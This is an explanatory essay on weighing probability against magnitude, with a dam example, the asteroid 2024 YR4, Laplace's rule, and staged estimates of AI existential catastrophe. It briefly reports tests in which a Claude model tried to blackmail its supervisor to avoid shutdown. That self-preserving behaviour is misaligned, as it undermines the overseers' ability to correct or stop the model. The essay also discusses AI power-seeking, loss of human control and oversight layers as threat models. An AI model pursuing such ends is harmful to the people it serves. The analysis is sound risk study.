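# Weighing Probability Against Magnitude in High-Stakes Decisions

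## What does weighing probability against stakes mean?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its standard method is to estimate how probable each possible outcome is and how good or bad it would be, then multiply the two. Safety regulators use this method to assess reactors and aircraft, and insurers use it to price policies. It works best where similar events have happened many times and each loss is modest. It is harder to apply when the stakes are large. Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence have few or no precedents, so their probability can't be estimated from past records, and when millions of lives could be lost, a small error in the probability can change the decision.

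The arithmetic is the same at every scale, so a small invented case can show it. A dam stands above a valley, and if it fails, the flood will kill 1,000 people. For $20 million, the owner can buy a repair that halves the chance of failure over the next thirty years. Should the owner pay?

### From evidence to a probability

An engineer's *credence* that a dam will fail is her degree of belief that it will, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. It depends on what she knows as well as on the dam. The concrete either has a hidden crack or doesn't, but a colleague who has read the construction records may hold a different credence without either of them making a mistake. If one in a thousand dams of this type has failed within thirty years, 0.1% is a sensible *prior*, which is the probability she gives the claim before considering a new piece of evidence.

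Now she finds muddy water seeping out at the foot of the dam. This should raise her estimate of the chance of failure only to the extent that such seepage is more common at dams that later fail than at dams that don't. Suppose inspectors find it at 50% of the dams that later fail and at 5% of the others. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the claim that this dam will fail, the ratio is 50/5, or 10.

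Bayes' theorem, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, combines the two numbers. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false:

P(fails | seepage) / P(stands | seepage) = P(fails) / P(stands) × P(seepage | fails) / P(seepage | stands)

The new odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. A likelihood ratio of 10 makes the odds 10 to 999, which is a probability of 10/1,009, or just under 1%.

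Counting dams gives the same answer and makes it easier to believe. Out of 100,000 such dams, 100 will fail, and 50 of those show seepage. Of the 99,900 that will stand, 4,995 also show seepage. That makes 5,045 dams with seepage, of which 50, or about 1%, will fail. People who hear that half of all failing dams show seepage may conclude that a dam with seepage has an even chance of failing, because they overlook the thousands of dams that show seepage and stand.

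If the engineer had found the foot of the dam dry, the likelihood ratio would have been 50/95, and her credence would have dropped to about 0.05%. The average of her two possible new credences, weighted by how likely each result was before she looked, is 0.1%, the same as her starting credence. This holds for any consistent set of beliefs, so someone who expects the evidence, on balance, to raise her credence ought to have raised it already.

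### From a probability to a decision

The other half of the problem is the size of the loss. American regulators value each death that a safety measure prevents at about $10 million, a figure based largely on the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. At that rate, the flood would be a $10 billion loss.

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of all its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With a 0.1% chance of failure, leaving the dam alone has an expected loss of $10 million. This is the average loss across many valleys in the same position, each of which would lose either nothing or everything.

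Write p for the probability of failure, L for the loss, r for the fraction of the risk that the repair removes and C for its cost. Without the repair the expected loss is p × L. With it, the owner pays C for certain and still bears an expected loss of p × (1 − r) × L. The repair is the better choice when the second total is smaller than the first, and after cancelling terms that comes to:

act if p × r × L > C

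The threshold probability is therefore C / (r × L). For the dam, it is $20 million divided by half of $10 billion, or 0.4%. If the repair removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 2%. If 10,000 people lived in the valley, it would fall to 0.04%.

Before the inspection, the owner should keep the money. At a probability of 0.1%, the repair prevents an expected loss of $5 million and costs four times as much. After the engineer finds the seepage, the same repair prevents an expected loss of nearly $50 million, so the owner should pay for it. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the likelihood ratio being exactly 10. With a prior of 0.1%, any ratio above about 4 raises the probability past the threshold, so an engineer who could only say "somewhere between 5 and 20" could still give the right advice.

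The dam was most likely to stand both before the inspection and after it, when the odds were 99 to 1 in its favor. A consultant hired to name the most likely outcome would have written the same report on both days, and would very probably have been right both times. The report would have been useless to the owner, whose decision depended entirely on the difference between the two small probabilities of failure.

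For the same reason, a 1% risk can deserve more effort than a 50% one. Suppose there is an even chance that a gate on the dam will jam and flood a road, at a cost of $1 million. The expected loss is $500,000. The expected loss from a 1% chance of collapse is $100 million, two hundred times as much, and it would be worth spending up to $50 million to halve it. But the gate may still deserve to be fixed first. If $50,000 fixes it for good, each dollar spent there prevents $10 of expected loss, against about $2.50 for each dollar spent on the dam. And if no repair could make the dam any safer, r would be zero and it would be worth spending nothing on strengthening it, however terrible the flood. The product of probability and loss is the most a remedy could be worth, but priorities also depend on how much each remedy reduces the expected loss and what it costs.

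### From value to utility

Expected value counts every dollar equally, whether it is a person's last or one of a million. Take a farmer on higher ground, who would survive the flood but lose $90,000 of her $100,000 total wealth. At a 1% chance of failure, her expected loss is $900. Most people in her place would pay well over $900 for full insurance, and that would be reasonable. *Expected utility* is calculated the same way as expected value, but it uses utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is, which need not rise in proportion to money, lives or years. If the farmer's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, as the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, insurance is worth up to about $2,300 to her. A similar adjustment can be made for the valley as a whole. Someone who thinks that losing an entire community is worse than losing 1,000 people in separate accidents should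 enter a larger L, which lowers the threshold for the repair.

Why should anyone rank choices by an average when they will live through only one of the outcomes? The best-known answers are two theorems. One is in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person choosing among lotteries with known probabilities. They assumed that she can compare any two lotteries and that her preferences don't run in a circle. They also assumed continuity, which means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse, so no outcome is so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs every ordinary gain. Finally, they assumed independence, which means that mixing the same third lottery into two options, in the same proportion, never changes which she prefers. From these assumptions they proved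 that she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, for some set of utilities that is unique apart from its zero and its unit.

Leonard Savage went further in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by not assuming known probabilities. His axioms concern only preferences among acts. One of them, the sure-thing principle, means roughly that an owner who would choose the repair if he knew the winter would be wet, and also if he knew it would be dry, should choose it without knowing which. Savage proved that a person who obeys all his axioms behaves as if she had a single probability for each event and a utility for each outcome.

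These results concern only consistency. An owner who cares nothing for the people in the valley can satisfy every axiom, and so can an engineer with an absurd prior. Some people also reject the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that many sensible people make choices that violate independence, and continuity seems much less plausible when the outcomes are enormous. Still, the theorems show that anyone who refuses to weigh probability against stakes in this way has to give up at least one particular assumption, and can reasonably be asked which one.

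### The asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers who watch for asteroid impacts routinely combine probability and magnitude. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected asteroid 2024 YR4, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Monitoring centres at NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), and an Italian centre called NEODyS, each calculated a roughly 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Further observations usually shrink such a figure, but this one kept growing, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA. NASA's estimate reached 0.55% on 21 January and passed 1% on 27 January. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, when ESA had 2.8% and NEODyS 2.3%. Two days later it was below 1%. The International Asteroid Warning Network's final notice (IAWN, 2025) put the chance at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, and ESA's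 *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gave 0.001% a day later.

ESA called this rise and fall an expected pattern. Early observations confine the asteroid's position in 2032 to a huge region of space that includes Earth. As better observations shrink the region, Earth fills a growing share of it for as long as it stays inside, and the probability climbs. Scientific American compared this to a bullet flying towards a paper target. As the forecast of where it will land narrows towards the middle, the bull's-eye takes up more of the remaining area, even if the bullet is going to miss. When another observation moves the edge of the region past Earth, the probability collapses.

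The averaging rule from the dam applies here too. At 3.1%, a consistent forecaster expects good enough observations to send the figure to zero in about 97 cases out of 100 and to certainty in the other three. Astronomers therefore had no reason to expect the figure to keep rising, and its collapse does not show that they made an error. Apophis, an asteroid discovered in 2004, peaked at 2.7% and also turned out to be a miss. If both probabilities were sound, two misses were by far the most likely result.

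For another year, the asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon on the same day in 2032. NASA (2026) ruled that out too in March 2026, after the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again, and now expects it to pass about 21,200 km above the lunar surface. The agency noted that its knowledge of the orbit had improved, while the orbit itself had not changed. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, estimates the diameter at about 61 metres and reports that the Webb data rule out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

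How much attention does a 3% chance of a 60-metre asteroid deserve? Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, built the Palermo scale to answer questions of this kind for specialists. They begin with expected energy, the probability of impact times the energy it would release, which is p × L with megatons of TNT in place of dollars. Then they compare the threat with the background, meaning the chance that some other object at least as energetic will hit Earth in the meantime:

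Palermo value = log₁₀ [ P / (f × T) ], with f = 0.03 × E^(−4/5)

Here P is the probability of impact, T the number of years until it, E the energy in megatons, and f the yearly frequency of impacts with at least that energy. A value of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background, and each whole step up or down is a factor of ten. In early 2025, NASA's assumptions about the size and density of 2024 YR4 implied an energy of about 7.7 megatons. That makes f about 0.0059 a year, or 4.6% over the 7.8 years until the possible impact. The peak impact probability of 3.1% was about two thirds of that, and the logarithm of the ratio is −0.17. ESA (2025) gives the peak value on the scale as −0.2.

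Set beside three cases that Chesley and colleagues worked out, the asteroid shows how little the probability settles by itself.

| Object | Chance of impact | Energy (megatons) | Expected energy (megatons) | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 SG344, for 2030 | 1 in 500 | 1.1 | 0.002 | −2.6 |
| 1997 XF11, all dates from 2039 to 2048 | 1 in 38,000 | 240,000 | 6.3 | −0.3 |
| 2024 YR4 at its peak, for 2032 | 1 in 32 | 7.7 | 0.24 | −0.2 |
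| Eros, in about a million years | 1 in a million | 160 million | 160 | −3.9 |

Astronomers have since ruled out the 2030 impact of 2000 SG344 and all the listed impacts of 1997 XF11. While both were still possible, 1997 XF11 was about 77 times less likely to hit than 2000 SG344, but its expected energy was nearly 3,000 times greater. The Torino scale, a simpler 0-to-10 scale for communicating with the public, rated them the same. Chesley and colleagues therefore suggested that monitoring centres search down to a fixed expected energy instead of a fixed probability, which would mean looking for much less likely impacts when the object is large. Eros has a far greater expected energy than the others, but over a million years the Earth will meet so many other large objects that Eros adds almost nothing to the danger.

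A Palermo value ranks threats but doesn't include the cost of a remedy or its chance of working, so it isn't enough to decide whether to launch a spacecraft. Under the space agencies' rule of thumb for that decision, their joint advisory group may begin planning a mission when an object over 50 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within fifty years. By the end of January 2025 the asteroid met all three conditions. Borzych reports that the group held off because telescopes could follow the object until April or May and waiting that long would do little harm. The best course in February 2025 was to observe the asteroid further before deciding. The rule for the dam leaves out that option because it compares only acting now with never acting.

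### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The probability of an asteroid impact is about as easy to estimate as that of any rare disaster. The laws of motion are not in dispute, and three independent teams put the chance at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used *risk* for situations like roulette or fire insurance, where theory or long records supply the probabilities, and *uncertainty* for those where nobody can measure them. The asteroid is close to the first kind. The dam is somewhere in between, because the engineer has records of other dams but must judge how closely hers resembles them. In *deep uncertainty*, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. A technology with no precedent can easily involve all three problems. Any single value for p in the formula is then open to dispute, and some decision rules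 do without one. But the formula still shows which disagreements about p affect the decision. Two people who put the dam's chance of failure at 1% and 5% would still agree about the repair, because both numbers are above 0.4%. They would have to resolve a disagreement between 0.1% and 1%, because those numbers are on opposite sides of that threshold.

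## Where do probabilities for unprecedented events come from?

People estimate the probability of nuclear war, or of humans losing control over machines, without anything like the records of other dams that an engineer can use. They rely on thin evidence and a good deal of judgement, and the choice of method often changes the estimate more than the evidence does.

### Counting quiet years

From 1946 to 2025, a period of eighty years, no country used a nuclear weapon in war. Dividing events by years gives a probability of zero for the next year, which nobody believes. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a better answer. He supposed that an event has some fixed but unknown probability in each trial, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial. After s events in n trials, Bayes' theorem then gives:

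P(event in the next trial) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

If an event hasn't occurred in 80 years, the *rule of succession* gives its probability in the next year as 1/82, or about 1.2%. The rule amounts to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without.

That estimate is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on when the count begins. If the record starts one year earlier, it includes the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the formula gives 2/83, which doubles the estimated risk to 2.4%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) recommends leaving out the first event when the forecaster chose the starting date to include it, because a record chosen that way is certain to contain an event.

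The estimate also depends on the length of a trial. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want the chance of one in the next ten. The first treats the decade as a single trial and gets 1/3. The second counts ten yearly trials and gets 10/21. They differ because, before any data, Laplace's assumption gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 with one trial and 1/11 with ten. Sevilla and Erdil remove the problem by dividing time into ever shorter trials. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is then 1 / (1 + t/T), whatever the unit of time. For eighty quiet years, this still gives a 1.2% chance of an event in the next year, and an even chance of at least one in the next eighty.

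There is also more than one way to express ignorance. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) compares Laplace's prior with one that the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed, which favours probabilities close to 0 or 1. For the eighty years without an event, Jeffreys' prior gives 0.6%, half of Laplace's figure. The choice of prior strongly affects the estimate when the record contains no events, but matters less when it contains many. Chile, for example, has had fourteen earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more since 1906. Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives a 56% chance of another before 2030, and Laplace's gives about 60%.

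The choice of *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar, can matter far more than any of this. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so Laplace's rule gives about a 1 in 300,000 chance of extinction next year. Someone who thinks that only the years since 1945 resemble the present would get 1 in 82, which is more than 3,600 times as high. The long record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because humans could only ever observe a record in which they had survived.

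Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to make these choices less arbitrary. He wanted the probability that researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and as cheaply. AI research began in 1956. Laplace's rule, after 64 years without success, gives 1/66 for the next year and 20% by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. Davidson replaced that 50% with a lower figure, drawn from classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He favoured something between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He also tried counting growth in research effort or computing power as trials, instead of years, with these results for 2036:

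| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The 64 years of failure would have lowered a forecaster's estimate only from 1 in 300 per year in 1956 to 1 in 364 by 2020. Failure is more useful for choosing between priors. The probability of 64 years without success was 1.5% under Laplace's rule and 82% under the 1-in-300 prior, so the record favours the second by more than 50 to 1. Davidson reweighted a set of rival priors in this way and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

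He deliberately ignored all evidence about what AI systems can do, so his figure was a prior for others to update. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) values the method mainly as a check on more detailed models, which may all share the same mistakes.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects all reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but the essay argues that none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This seems right, but people still have to decide what to do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares people in this position to the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials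 either. They reasoned about how the disaster would happen, using evidence from a few earlier flights and what they knew about rubber seals in cold weather.

### Multiplying the stages of a disaster

A forecaster can turn such reasoning into a number by breaking the disaster into stages, estimating the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying these probabilities. The best-known example for AI is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, and that make plans with an understanding of how power works.

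| Stage, by 2070 | Credence, given the stages above |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to use, are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
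| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Even if he had become certain of the first stage, the product would have risen only to 8%, so if he kept the same six stages, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other five.

When Carlsmith entered his lowest and highest reasonable values at every stage, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The exercise is still good for locating disagreements, because a reader who thinks 5% is absurd can point to which of the six figures they dispute.

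Critics of such chains have a more general complaint, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People hesitate to give any uncertain claim a probability above about 90%. Six stages at 90% each give a combined probability of 53%, and twenty give 12%, so a sceptic can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. People also find it hard to suppose that the earlier stages have happened. The estimate for the fifth stage should assume that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and that the usual precautions have failed. Anyone still picturing the present will probably give too low a figure. A catastrophe might also happen without passing through every stage.

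Carlsmith accepts all three points as risks of the method. He replies that a shorter argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes really do require many conditions. He also redid the calculation with three stages, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check because he already knew the longer version's answer. He would add a percentage point or two for routes that his stages leave out. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust any long chain that nobody has tried to shorten, though not to multiply his figure by ten.

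### Multiplying the layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask what would have to go right. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity (*alignment*), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (*oversight*). Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the success of the technical barrier, the ban, alignment and oversight:

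P(catastrophe) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, C) × P(not O | not T, C, A)

If each of four layers has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. At 90% each it is 66%, and at 10% each it is 0.01%. Success rates of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in that order, give 21.6%.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because they think each layer faces serious obstacles. A ban, for example, would have to hold across rival countries for thousands of years. Even someone who is 80% confident that one of the first two layers will hold must be at least 75% confident in the other two together to bring the total risk below 5%. But high confidence in a single layer is enough for optimism, since anyone 99% sure of alignment gets a total risk below 1%, whatever the other figures are. The estimate therefore depends largely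 on whether the obstacles rule out such confidence. Svarc presses them on this point in a commentary that defends the alignment route.

The 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5% are estimates of different things, so one does not confirm the other. Carlsmith's covers one kind of catastrophe before 2070, while the 6.25% covers any destruction of humanity by AI over a few thousand years, including outcomes in which people survive but can no longer direct their own lives.

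Grossi (2025) discusses dependence between the layers most directly, in *What are the odds?*. He points out that the best tool for overseeing powerful AI may be other AI, which is only trustworthy if alignment has succeeded. If half of oversight's chance of success depends on such methods, that chance drops from 50% to 25% once alignment has failed, and the total rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third depends on aligned AI and another third on banning the research, both are lost by the time oversight has to work, and the total is 10.4%. This criticism doesn't invalidate the formula, which already uses conditional probabilities, but it would be a mistake to fill it with figures estimated for each layer in isolation.

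Grossi's other example adds a fifth layer for survival by some unknown route, since the four layers may not be the only ones. Giving it 50% as well lowers the total to 3.1%. If the unknown route is really four separate routes at 50% each, the total falls to 0.39%. Someone who assigns 50% to everything she is ignorant about can therefore reach 10.4% or 0.39%, depending on how she divides up what she doesn't know. Some philosophers conclude that she should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

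In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung uses incomplete lists to bound the risk. Leaving a route out of a list of ways to survive overstates the risk, so that list gives an upper bound if its individual figures are sound. On the same condition, a list of routes to disaster gives a lower bound, since any omission understates the risk. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their own estimate is an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare their method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, where the actual reason is rarely one that nobody thought of. The comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people have seen many others miss parties but have no such experience of AI catastrophe.

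A more practical response is to reduce how much is unknown. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that separate teams write detailed stories of possible AI disasters and that insurers estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they received the street corner, wind direction and amount of caesium for an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, and were asked what they would have to pay. Such stories can't predict an attack, but once someone has imagined a disaster, people can at least argue about its odds.

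### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Each of these calculations gives a probability on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this assumption can hide when the calculated risk is tiny. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and that, if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million. Her overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

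A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, despite having strong reasons to be careful. An argument can also fail in its background theory or in the model that applies the theory to the case. If theory, model and calculation are each 99% reliable, the chance of a flaw is about 3%. Work on AI risk contains arithmetic errors too. The preprint of *AI Survival Stories* gives a 24% to 81% chance of destruction when each layer has a 5% to 25% chance of success, but the lower figure should be 32%.

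Physicists faced this problem when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human reasoning is reliable enough to justify so low an overall credence, because the chance of an error in the reasoning is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

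The weak point of the correction is its estimate of the risk if the argument fails. In the example, that second 1 in 1,000 was a guess. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for ruling out a disaster, but does not by itself make the disaster likely. If the reader had put that risk at one in a billion as well, the flaw would have added only one in a trillion, and the report's figure would have stood.

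A mistake could also have made the risk look too high, but Ord and colleagues answer that at one in a billion there is almost no room for the true figure to be lower. This reply works only for very small estimates. A flaw in an argument that gives 5%, like Carlsmith's, could move the answer in either direction. They accept that no argument is free of doubt, but reply that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. The collider's defenders had a second argument, which was that the Earth and the stars have survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays at higher energies.

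### Learning from near misses

Even if a catastrophe has never happened, lesser incidents may have happened many times. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* discusses using them to estimate the catastrophe's probability, by multiplying the chance of some initial event by the chance that it becomes severe enough to count as a catastrophe. Suppose that in eight of the eighty quiet years a false alarm or a crisis nearly led to nuclear war. Laplace's rule gives 9/82, or 11%, for another such year, and 1/10 for a crisis that ends in nuclear use, since none of the eight did. The product is 1.1%, almost the same as the estimate from the quiet years alone. Counting near misses adds so little because each one shows both that dangerous situations are common and that something stopped this one. The details of the near misses are more informative than their number. For example, 1/10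 is probably too high if three separate safeguards were still in place each time, but it may be too low if everything depended on one officer who ignored a warning on his screen.

Incidents also change the risk itself, because people respond to them. Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots" before any AI failure on the trillion-dollar scale, and his 35% chance of avoiding such a failure rests partly on people responding to them. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts the research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. Grossi describes the opposite danger, in which a frightening incident leads to an attempted ban, research loses its funding, and powerful AI arrives anyway when the methods for controlling it are out of date. So even someone who knows exactly how close an incident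 came to disaster can't tell whether it raises or lowers the long-run risk without a view of how governments and companies will react.

People also disagree about what an incident is evidence of. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down, and count such results as evidence against alignment being easy. Others don't find such results persuasive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found two camps, one that regards AI as a controllable tool and one that regards it as an uncontrollable agent.

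Suppose one member of each camp starts with a 10% credence that advanced AI will escape control, and both agree that if it will, tests would find blackmail 90% of the time. The first thinks tests would find it 80% of the time even if later models were going to be harmless, because models are trained on human stories. Her likelihood ratio is 90/80, so finding blackmail raises her credence to 11%. The second thinks tests would find blackmail only 20% of the time if later models were going to be harmless, so his ratio is 90/20 and his credence rises to 33%. A third observer might take the discovery as a sign that testing catches problems early and lower her estimate. All three can apply Bayes' theorem correctly and still disagree, because they have to supply the likelihoods themselves.

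Before the next round of tests, they could write down how often they expect each result under each hypothesis, which would make the disagreement easier to settle and expose one-sided updating. The man who went from 10% to 33% would, by his own figures, have had to drop to 1.4% if the tests had found no blackmail. If he would have stayed near 10% in that case, his rise to 33% was not justified.

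## How accurate are long-range forecasts?

When something happens that a forecaster gave a 10% chance, either she was wrong or an unlikely thing happened, and one outcome isn't enough to tell which. To measure a forecaster's accuracy, researchers therefore collect many forecasts with known outcomes and score them all by the same rule.

### Scoring rules

The most common rule is the *Brier score*, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

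Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 10% chance of falling within a year. If it survives, she scores (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01. If it falls, she scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score under this rule by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 10%, her expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Reporting either 20% or zero would raise it to 0.10. Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*. The logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, is also proper, but it penalizes misplaced confidence far more heavily. When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 4.6, one who gave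 it 0.1% scores 6.9, and one who ruled it out scores infinity.

Forecasting accurately on average takes two skills. The first is *calibration*, which means matching stated probabilities to frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The second is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. A forecaster who gives every country the world's average chance of a coup is well calibrated but lacks the second skill, so the forecasts don't help identify where the next coup is likely.

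Calibration is very hard to test for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 30 unrelated events and none of them happens. Her forecasts were probably too high, because a calibrated forecaster would get that result only 4% of the time. An equally strong test takes 300 events at 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%. Distinguishing a true rate of 1% from one of 2% takes roughly 1,000 events. The Brier score hardly helps. If the true rate is 1%, a forecaster who always says 1% averages 0.0099, and one who always says zero averages 0.0100. Yet those two forecasts would lead the dam owner to opposite decisions, since his repair was worth buying at any probability above 0.4%.

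### Political forecasts over 25 years

The best-known study of expert forecasting is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He asked 284 specialists for probabilities of political and economic events, mostly one, three or five years ahead. The specialists did little better in their own fields than people from other fields did. On questions such as whether a leader would lose office, they also had trouble beating a simple rule that assumed past frequencies would continue. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, faster for some regions and subjects than for others. Tetlock had almost no results beyond five years, though many people took the book to show that long-range forecasting is futile.

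Few older forecasts can show how accurate long-range forecasting is. Open Philanthropy looked for long-range forecasts to score and found that many were too vague to judge. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if nobody still collects the relevant statistics decades later.

Tetlock had, however, put a few longer questions to small groups in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year answers came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored them. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede. Everyone worked quickly,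 at about a minute per country. The last three columns give average Brier scores:

| Question | Years ahead | How often it happened | Always forecasting that frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
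| | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The rule had an unfair advantage over the forecasters because it used the frequency of change, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Even so, the nuclear specialists had half the rule's error at 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% probability to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists were no more accurate than the others, and errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear questions.

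This is good evidence that some 25-year forecasts are worth having, but it comes from very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only new nuclear powers it covers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance". A government with a weapons programme and a dangerous neighbour in 1997 was likely to have both ten years later, so anyone who knew those two facts could predict a good deal about the future. Forecasters can infer much less from present conditions when the causes themselves are changing quickly.

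The answers also show a common mistake about long periods. If an event has the same chance f in each of T periods, the chance that it happens at least once is:

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 20% chance every five years is therefore a 36% chance over ten years and 67% over twenty-five. Most people who gave a five-year figure of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists, who were also the most accurate, came closest to the formula.

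### Forecasts of AI progress

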